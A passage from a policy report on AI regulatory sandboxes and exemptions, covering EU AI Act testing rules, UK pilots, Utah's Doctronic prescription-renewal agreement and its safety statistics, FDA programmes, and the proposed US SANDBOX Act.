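The learning condition is less exact. The company must report the final outcomes, but Article 60 does not specify what to measure or how well the system must perform. An authority that wants to know whether the software unfairly rejects older applicants should insist that the plan include that measurement, because the measurement may be impossible to reconstruct later.

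### Cars, aircraft and machinery

The original Article 60 covered only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the article to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It also added Article 60a for products that have their own approval systems, including cars and aircraft. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, so Article 60a can cover industrial robots.

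Article 60a allows such tests only if a member state adopts a framework for them and notifies the Commission before using it. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent, the time limit and incident reports. The company and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* shows that lawmakers left out the requirement that people be able to reverse the system's decisions. They had little choice, since nobody can reverse a car's decision not to brake. But the framework need only "ensure a high level of protection" in its place, and a company could interpret that phrase in many ways. Consent does not fill the gap either. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, which seems to leave out a pedestrian who happens to cross the road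 in front of the car.

The tests must comply with the existing law for each product, but that law must not impede them "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A carmaker and an authority could easily disagree about which safety rules to set aside. National frameworks would be much clearer if they listed those rules and named a substitute for each.

### The exception for emergencies

Article 46 allows a high-risk system onto the market while its conformity assessment is under way. RGPD's *Article 46* lists the permitted grounds: exceptional reasons of public security, or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A market surveillance authority can authorise a specific system in its own country for a limited period, after receiving a request with reasons. During a flood, for example, it could authorise software that decides which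 emergency calls to answer first.

Under Article 46, the authority can allow a system to be used before its formal assessment is complete, but only if the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements. The assessment must still be completed without undue delay. American emergency use authorisation requires much less. Article 46 does not protect the supplier from liability.

Police and civil protection authorities may, in justified cases, start using a system before they have authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, part of the Act's official explanation. They must apply for authorisation during or soon after the system's use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the system's outputs, such as a list of suspects, but they cannot undo an arrest already made because of those outputs.

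The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states when it grants an authorisation. They have 15 days to object, and the authority must withdraw the authorisation if the Commission finds it unjustified. But Article 46 sets no maximum term and does not require the supplier to monitor how the system performs in the emergency. An authority would be wise to add an expiry date and a duty to report, given how long unreviewed Covid-19 tests stayed in use in the United States.

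### Deadlines and missing rules

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before every member state was due to have a working sandbox, and moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

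Member states needed more time. In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted only one country, Spain, with a sandbox in operation. Five were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. The European Parliamentary Research Service was still relying on her count in April 2026. Spain had created its sandbox by royal decree in 2023, before the Act became law, so that firms could practise meeting the coming requirements.

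The Commission must adopt common rules on who can join a sandbox, how firms apply and leave, and what terms they accept. It published a draft in late 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft would let small firms take part for free and authorities could recover their costs from larger ones. The Commission had not adopted the rules by April 2026, and the Omnibus then required them to cover sandbox governance as well. Countries that started early have had to design their programmes without knowing the final rules.

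The AI Office may now open its own sandbox, though the Omnibus sets no deadline for it. It would cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with some exceptions, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. This is the EU sandbox most likely to include products built on frontier models. Lawmakers gave small and medium-sized firms priority access to it, but few small firms train their own general-purpose models or run a very large platform.

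On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced a recommendation on sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council asks countries to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, confidentiality and how a product leaves the sandbox, and to have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The Council states that such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

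The recommendation is not binding. The Commission proposed it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to its announcement on Europalov, so it does not alter the AI Act's sandboxes. It could still matter to an AI company whose main obstacle is a national licensing rule. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Its success will depend on whether governments change a rule after a successful experiment, which South Korean ministries have often been slow to do.

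### Britain's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the British government's technology department asked for evidence on a proposed AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products while some regulations were temporarily suspended or modified. It suggested starting with healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing. Either the government would run the Lab centrally or individual regulators would run their own parts of it.

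The call for evidence gave ministers no new power. Like the FCA in its financial sandbox, they cannot suspend an Act of Parliament without Parliament's authorisation, so the Lab would need legislation for its most ambitious trials. The government also raised the possibility of making successful changes permanent by a faster route than a new Act, which would reduce the risk that a good product has to be withdrawn because Parliament has not had time to change the law.

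Participants would need a licence, and officials could stop a test and fine the company if it broke the licence terms. The government also suggested that some protections, such as consumer and workers' rights, should not be relaxed. The wording of these limits will matter more than the list of sectors. A power to modify "regulations that hinder AI" could be used to change almost any safety rule, because most safety rules restrict what someone can do.

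### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, opened a much narrower sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024. The agency uses it to work out with companies, hospitals and other experts what evidence makers of AI devices should have to provide. The Airlock does not exempt products from device law, and taking part does not amount to approval.

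The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot, which ran until spring 2025. One predicted which patients with chronic lung disease were likely to become seriously ill, and another drafted the conclusions of radiology reports. A third used medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions, and a fourth helped plan cancer care. The fifth monitored other AI products in hospitals for signs of worsening performance.

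Each technology raised a problem that older device rules handle badly. A language model can produce a fluent radiology report that contains an invented finding, so its maker needs a way to measure how often that happens. A prediction about a patient's lungs is of little use if the doctor cannot tell when to distrust it. A device that worked well when it was approved can become less accurate after a hospital changes its scanners or starts treating different patients.

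The Airlock's second phase began in 2025 with seven technologies, including tools for clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis, eye disease and obesity treatment. Twelve products across the two phases are enough to show whether a testing method is practical, but far too few to establish how often such devices harm patients. The Airlock is therefore better suited to developing a missing standard than to deciding whether a particular product should go on sale.

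### Too few staff and too little reason to join

Critics of these programmes argue that regulators lack the staff to run them, and the evidence supports this for the EU. Member states have to recruit and train people for new, technical work, and 16 had announced no plans a year before the original deadline. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but only within the normal budget process.

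A shortage of staff does more damage outside a sandbox than inside one. An overstretched authority can limit the number of firms in its sandbox, and the main effect is that other firms have to wait. Under Article 60, however, the same authority may approve a test on real people by failing to answer within 30 days. The Omnibus has widened the range of products for which companies can submit test plans, so more plans could go unread. National governments can exclude this tacit approval in their own law, at least for medical devices and other products that could injure someone.

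The other criticism, that firms have little reason to join, is hard to rebut until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act lets a company sell a new recruitment system without a conformity assessment, and the company can go on selling the same model after the deadline unless it significantly changes the design. Testing the system under Article 60 would require a plan, registration, consent and a time limit. Because the rules for temporary testing are currently stricter than those for an ordinary sale, a company in a hurry has good reason to skip the trial.

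Firms should have more reason to join a sandbox once the requirements apply, because they will then benefit from protection from fines, and an exit report could shorten the assessment. AI developers also update their products often, so many of them will not be able to rely for long on having launched before the requirements applied. Small firms may value the free advice most. The British financial sandbox suggests that investors may also treat admission as a mark of quality, even when it brings no legal relief.

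Authorities could make sandboxes more attractive by accepting test results from them as evidence in the conformity assessment, so that firms do not have to repeat the work. They would need to be just as willing to record failures in exit reports, because otherwise companies will look for the authority that writes the most favourable ones.

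## AI prescription renewals in Utah and FDA policy on medical AI, 2024 to 2026

In Europe, AI companies can often skip a supervised trial because the rules it would relax do not yet apply. In the United States, the law already reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a company needs permission before its software can renew prescriptions. In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement giving that permission to Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot.

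Utah has published the agreement, some early results and its dispute with its medical board, so outsiders can examine this exemption more closely than most. But a state can waive only state law. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some software, has so far not intervened in the pilot.

### What Utah's 2024 law allows

Utah's legislature passed SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in 2024. The Act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" that conditionally exempt an applicant from a rule. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, requires an applicant to show that it has the skill and money to test its product and a plan for monitoring the risks. The product must also offer consumers substantial benefits that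 may outweigh those risks.

Each agreement has to specify the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office must audit the company regularly. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company gains no property right in it. Utah can end a pilot by email, without the kind of hearing that delayed Makena's withdrawal.

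The first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenage students. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period in which the company could correct the app if it had conversations that require a therapist's licence. That agreement softened the penalty for an accidental breach, whereas Doctronic wanted permission to do something the law forbids.

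### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah officials and Doctronic signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and Deseret News (2026) reported the announcement on 6 January. The signed text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It permits Doctronic's software to authorise prescription renewals, and Utah's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division also sets aside some telehealth rules. The promise is firmer than ordinary enforcement discretion because a statute authorises it and the company can cite a contract.

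The agreement protects doctors as well. Each renewal names a physician as the prescriber, but the division will not discipline that physician merely for being named if he or she never dealt with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this clause. A patient can still sue the company or the doctor.

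The attached list has 192 drugs, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191. The list includes vitamin D, antihistamines, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Doctronic may not renew controlled substances such as opioids, start a new drug or change a dose. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

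A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to one.

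Physician review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the agreement, clinicians review prescriptions soon after they are issued in the second phase, and an official letter of April 2026 also describes this step. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, omits the phase and goes from full review to a sample of about 10%. As the summary correctly reports, the rules later changed, and each medication group must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office must also approve the move.

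The change is an improvement because, under the old count, enough easy antacid renewals could have moved blood thinners into the second phase. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of a few hundred. But drugs in the same group can still carry different risks. Apixaban is in the same class as aspirin but is much more dangerous to renew by mistake.

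The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the software, but its main weakness is that it sets no minimum rate. The office's later agreement with Legion Health, for psychiatric renewals, does set minimums. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and then reach 99% on 1,000 more.

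Every month Doctronic must report how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. Before using the system, patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI. They must also be able to see beforehand how the company will use their data and where to complain. The required notice does not include the system's error rate. Doctronic may not advertise its participation without the office's written approval, which reduces the danger of riskwashing.

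The 2025 agreement has no insurance clause and only requires, in general terms, adequate financial resources. The office's FAQ now says that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. If a young company insures itself, a badly injured patient is protected only if the company can still pay when the claim succeeds.

Doctronic can also end the agreement at any time, but it would then lose its permission to renew prescriptions by software. The lender Upstart lost no such permission when it gave up its no-action letter. Doctronic will therefore probably remain bound by Utah's reporting duties for as long as it wants to do this business.

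### Five months of results on 100 requests

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, when physicians had to approve each renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the results as percentages.

The software proposed renewing 72 of 100 requests. A Doctronic physician accepted about 66 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or seven. A second physician reviewed those cases and accepted about four, which brought the total accepted to 70. The software referred the remaining 28 requests to a physician. Physicians agreed that about 19 of them needed attention and considered the other nine referrals unnecessary.

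The success rate is 91% counting only the proposed renewals that the first physician accepted, and 97% counting those that at least one of the two physicians accepted. Human Progress reproduces a comment that calls the results "very reasonable" based on the higher figure.

The second review could only raise the score, because it covered only the cases the first physician had questioned and not the 66 renewals the first physician had accepted. If two physicians decided by tossing coins, each would approve half of the renewals, but 75% would get approval from at least one of them. A fair test would send a random sample of all 72 renewals to a second physician who did not know the first one's decisions.

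The state told the medical board that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, according to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This standard is sensible because doctors disagree about renewals. But the state's claim cannot be confirmed from the published percentages, which do not show how often two physicians would agree on an ordinary case.

The first physician's 91% is the more useful figure for deciding whether to enter the second phase, because in that phase the six or seven questioned prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before any doctor looked at them. Even on the generous count, about two in every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that neither physician was ready to approve. Most of these might have done no harm. The office reports that Doctronic rated its early disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

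All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which needs good agreement rates to advance. Even an honest doctor with a long queue may approve the software's recommendation by habit if they see it first. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warns of such "rubber-stamp approval" in its letter to the state. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, a reviewer might never learn that the patient had one. An independent doctor who interviewed a sample of patients without seeing the software's answer would be a much better check. The office has begun an independent review and promises in its slides that the reported data will be validated by an outside party.

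Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to reduce unnecessary referrals. This would help patients like the nine who saw a doctor needlessly, but the system could also fail to refer some patients like the 19 who needed one. The office wrote that it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious. If Doctronic does change the setting, physicians should review the new version in full for a while, because the agreement rates measured on the old version will no longer apply.

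### What zero serious incidents can prove

About three months after launch, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also says that an outside "red team", hired to attack the system, found possible weaknesses under hostile use. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

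A clean record is more reassuring when it covers more renewals. Suppose each renewal independently has the same probability p of causing a serious incident. The chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n renewals without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

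After 250 renewals without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83. After 1,250, the limit falls to 0.24%, or about one in 417. Utah would need 30,000 renewals without a serious incident to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. The state could therefore detect a grossly unsafe system in the first two phases, but not one that seriously harms one patient in a thousand.

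Unreported incidents also raise the limit. If Doctronic and the state hear about only half of incidents, the limit after 250 renewals doubles to 2.4%. Under-reporting is likely, since a patient who bleeds a month after a renewal may go to a hospital that is unaware of Doctronic. Because a physician approved every prescription in the first phase, the clean record reflects the software and the physician together. The third phase removes the physician from at least 90% of renewals.

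Sampling in that phase would catch common errors but miss most rare ones. If two of a month's 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a 5% random sample would miss both about 90% of the time, and a 10% sample would 81% of the time. Utah could improve these odds with little extra work by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a small share of vitamin renewals.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing and disciplining doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for new side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. A patient who keeps getting refills without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment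 for years.

The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It also says that the board's role is advisory and suggests that the letter should have come out of a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chairman, later described the state's attitude as "And no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

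The state had the better argument on suspension, because stopping a phase with full physician review would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of evidence. The board was right about consultation, because its members knew the risks of particular drugs. The state changed the list and the screening questions after members of the medical and pharmacy boards commented. The state has since set up a working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals.

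National doctors' groups have also pressed for stronger terms. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

### Records, liability and the critics in the medical journals

Medical journals published several critiques in the spring. According to Public Citizen, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that monitoring treatment and adjusting doses are core medical tasks better left to licensed professionals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, discusses the state's agreement with Doctronic. TechTarget reports that its author, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello, has two main worries. The contract is unclear about who is responsible for an injury, and a company may expand or alter an accepted system without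 facing the same scrutiny again.

The evidence before launch was also limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Urgent care mostly deals with new, short-lived complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a chronic illness has changed since the last visit. Public Citizen, citing a JAMA article by Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson, objects that the system was tested in settings unlike the one where patients now use it.

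The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered some of these criticisms in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not kidney function, blood pressure or a new pregnancy. The office considered making Doctronic obtain the patient's full medical record or arrange a free call with a physician. Instead, it chose to have the company recommend both and record why patients decline.

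The memo's best argument was a comparison with existing practice. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the doctor's approval, and busy clinics renew many prescriptions with little review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule on records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. However, the memo concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

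The memo is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. A few pages later it calls for blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots. It also calls for questions about bleeding before each renewal of those three, but not before renewals of ticagrelor, a similar drug that Doctronic may renew.

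The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied responsibility for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore, so the cap would have been $200 for almost every patient. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. This addresses part of Mello's concern, but a patient must still show that the software, not the illness, caused the injury.

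Supporters stress the harm from missed medicines. The memo cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking drugs as prescribed. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of these lapses to difficulty getting a prescription, but that includes patients who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal will not help. The state acknowledged in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It could gather evidence by comparing how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere run out of their medicine.

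### First prescriptions in October 2026

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Its agreement allows one extension of up to a year, though the amended statute would allow two, and the office describes any continuation as a new decision. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's wider experiment.

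Utah meanwhile approved three more pilots. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, they could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla Health's can issue a patient's first prescription.

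Nolla's system examines photographs of an adult's face, asks a fixed set of questions and chooses among preapproved acne creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must turn away patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

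| Pilot | Physician review before issue | Review of every case after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Sampling, plus audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

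Utah drew on the dispute over Doctronic in its rules for pilots in which AI starts new treatments. The rules call for two independent physicians to approve each early prescription, although ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one in Nolla's case. Agreement must reach 95%, and the system must block every case that it should. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the whole pilot to full physician review.

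Acne is a reasonable condition for testing first prescriptions because a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, and the software could mistake another condition for acne. A hundred patients are enough to show whether this happens often, but too few to show whether the software would overlook a rare skin cancer.

### The FDA's silence on Utah

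Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves basic federal questions open, including whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed the FDA's permission before patients used it. The same questions apply to Doctronic. Its executives regard the software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had approached the FDA. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that FDA guidance makes such software a device.

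A state can decide who may sign a prescription, and federal law can still decide whether software that treats patients must be reviewed first. Utah's agreement does not settle whether Doctronic's software needs that review, but it makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. If the software is a device that requires authorisation and Doctronic has none, the company is breaking its contract with Utah as well as federal law.

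The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Public Citizen quotes an article warning that the agency might "look the other way" and leave patients without any assurance of safety. The FDA's stance resembles enforcement discretion, but without a published policy or any federal conditions. If the FDA had treated the pilot as a trial of an experimental device, an ethics board would have had to approve it before it began. Instead, Utah alone decides how much evidence is enough, and the agreement gives the FDA no right to see the monthly reports.

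### TEMPO

The FDA has been more explicit about some other digital products. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for devices that help manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, back pain and depression. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Participating manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect performance data and report it to the agency.

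TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment experiment that rewards providers for improving patients' health. This gives companies a reason to measure results such as blood pressure, whereas Doctronic's main published measure is whether a doctor agreed with its software. It also limits TEMPO's first users to patients whose providers have joined ACCESS.

TEMPO relies on enforcement discretion, which the FDA also used for Covid-19 antibody tests in 2020. TEMPO is safer than the antibody test policy in one respect, because the FDA selects the companies. It would be safer still if someone other than the manufacturer checked the data.

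### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper contains 26 questions and is not guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper proposes no change of policy and does not address whether its ideas fit the FDA's current legal powers.

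The paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures independence, from general information through advice and supervised action to fully autonomous action. The other measures the harm from relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. The FDA would ask for more evidence as a function moved up either axis. Nolla's software in its later stages would be highly independent, but the harm from a wrong answer would mostly be limited. Doctronic's would be just as independent, but the harm could be trivial for an antihistamine and severe for a blood thinner.

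Before release, a device would face a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train. According to the FDA, developers would first test it on benchmarks outside the clinic, then confirm its performance in clinical use. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a similar licensing system for AI, with common standards. Utah officials have outlined a version in which the FDA would evaluate the training and the state would supervise a "digital residency". If regulators adopted any of these proposals, a pilot like Doctronic's would have a standard to meet at the end.

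The paper then discusses monitoring after release. The main question for any conditional exemption is whether better monitoring can justify accepting less certainty beforehand. The argument that it can is strong where harm is frequent enough to notice, appears quickly and is easy to undo, as with a rash from an acne cream. A small trial would find such a problem, and a longer study before release would mainly delay treatment.

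The argument is much weaker for harm that is rare or looks like the disease. If a patient's kidneys decline and the software renews a blood thinner at the old dose, a fatal bleed may follow weeks later, and the doctors who treat it may never connect it with the renewal. Monitoring would have to use hospital and insurance records to compare patients who used the software with similar people who saw a doctor. Without those records, a regulator that accepted weaker evidence before release would have no better evidence afterwards.

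A device can also change after approval. The law firm Katten notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model their product is built on, a general AI model that another company often supplies. An update to that model could alter how the device interprets a patient's answers, even if the manufacturer changed nothing. A manufacturer could guard against this by staying on one version of the model and repeating the original tests before switching to a new one.

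## Proposals for general AI waivers in US federal law, 2025 to 2026

Utah can promise Doctronic not to enforce the state's own rules, but it cannot stop federal regulators from enforcing theirs. Two proposals in Congress would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced on 10 September 2025, would cover almost any federal regulation. A section of the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, would cover the rules for banks and some other financial firms. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

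Most earlier exemptions covered one kind of product, and a specialist regulator set the terms. The SANDBOX Act would use the same procedure for a mortgage lender's software and a hospital robot, with a White House office in charge.

### Who could apply, and for which rules

Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), an applicant must have an American business or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It can apply for a waiver for a product that contains AI "in whole or in part", or for a business model or production method that uses AI. A chemical company that ran its plant with AI could ask for relief from a pollution rule, though it would have to explain why it needed the waiver.

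A waiver can cover guidance, bulletins and nearly any agency regulation, including one that Congress ordered the agency to write, but it cannot set aside a statute. This limit affects some of the rules that companies most want to escape. Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret. That duty is also in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so waiving the regulation would not remove it.

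Car safety standards, by contrast, are regulations. A company that received a SANDBOX waiver of them might avoid the usual cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, because the bill allows testing "on a limited basis" but sets no number. The agency would have to write a limit into the agreement.

### Ninety days to refuse

A company would apply to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who would have 14 days to pass the application to every agency whose rules it affects. Each agency would then have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. It would weigh the benefits, including jobs and the applicant's own efficiency, against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices.

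The bill defines these risks narrowly. A health and safety risk must be "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on health, so a small chance of killing many people may not qualify. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which seems to exclude purely financial losses, such as those from an overpriced loan. The list does not mention privacy or discrimination, although an agency could sometimes treat a privacy violation or an act of discrimination as an unfair practice.

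Under the SANDBOX Act, if an agency misses the deadline, the Director presumes that the agency has no objection and may proceed. Drug trials can also start if the FDA does not respond, but the FDA has staff to read the applications, whereas the Act provides no money for agencies to hire reviewers.

An agency that refuses a waiver must explain how it could cause harm, how likely that is, and why the agency could not approve part of the request or reduce the risk. The company can then appeal to the Director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. The Director could therefore overrule the FDA on a medical device, or the road safety regulator on a car, without having either agency's expertise.

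The Director can also propose a waiver without a company's request. Kraus points out that if an agency refuses, the Director also decides the appeal. Once such a waiver exists, any company can apply to use it. Each must still sign an agreement, but the result would be closer to suspending a rule for an industry than to running a trial.

### A compliant product that proves dangerous

A waiver takes effect once the company signs an agreement with the Director and the agency. The agreement lists the waived rules and the steps the company will take to reduce the risks the agency identified. If an incident harms a consumer, the company must report it within 72 hours. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the 72 hours start when the incident occurs, so a company could miss the deadline before it learns of the incident.

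The first term is two years, and the company can ask for four renewals, so the permission can last up to ten years. The Director "shall grant" each renewal unless circumstances have changed enough to require a new or amended application, or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The agencies have no formal role in this decision, and the company does not have to show why its permission should continue.

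The Director can revoke a waiver if the company breaks the agreement, but must first allow at least 30 days to correct the breach. Steptoe observes that the bill expressly permits revocation only for non-compliance, and says this gives applicants useful certainty. Suppose a company sells a home robot under a waiver and agrees to limit its speed. In the third month, the robot starts injuring children in a way nobody foresaw. The company keeps to the speed limit and reports each injury on time, so the Director has no stated ground for revoking the waiver, which still has about 21 months to run.

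An agency could still use a power the waiver does not cover, such as a statutory power to order a recall, or try to issue an emergency rule. Injured customers could sue for damages or ask a court to stop the sales, because the bill preserves consumers' existing rights to do so. State authorities could probably still enforce their own laws. But these remedies require another law that covers the same danger, and the waived regulation may have been the only one that did. At the end of the term, the injuries would probably count as a change of circumstances, which would let the Director refuse to renew the waiver.

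An agency could protect the public better through the agreement, by requiring the company to stop after a named event, such as a second serious injury. The company is immune from enforcement only while it complies with the agreement, so if it ignored this clause, the agency could enforce the waived rule at once, without waiting 30 days for a revocation. But the bill describes the agreement's terms as a response to risks in the agency's written decision, so a company could object to a clause about unforeseen dangers. An agency that missed its deadline would have no written decision to base any terms on.

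The FDA can end a device trial even if the company has obeyed every condition, and Utah can end an agreement in the same way. Congress could fix the SANDBOX Act by adding one sentence that lets an agency suspend a waiver immediately on evidence of serious danger. Companies would lose some certainty, but to keep it they would be asking the public to accept an untested product.

### Disclosure, reports and the repeal list

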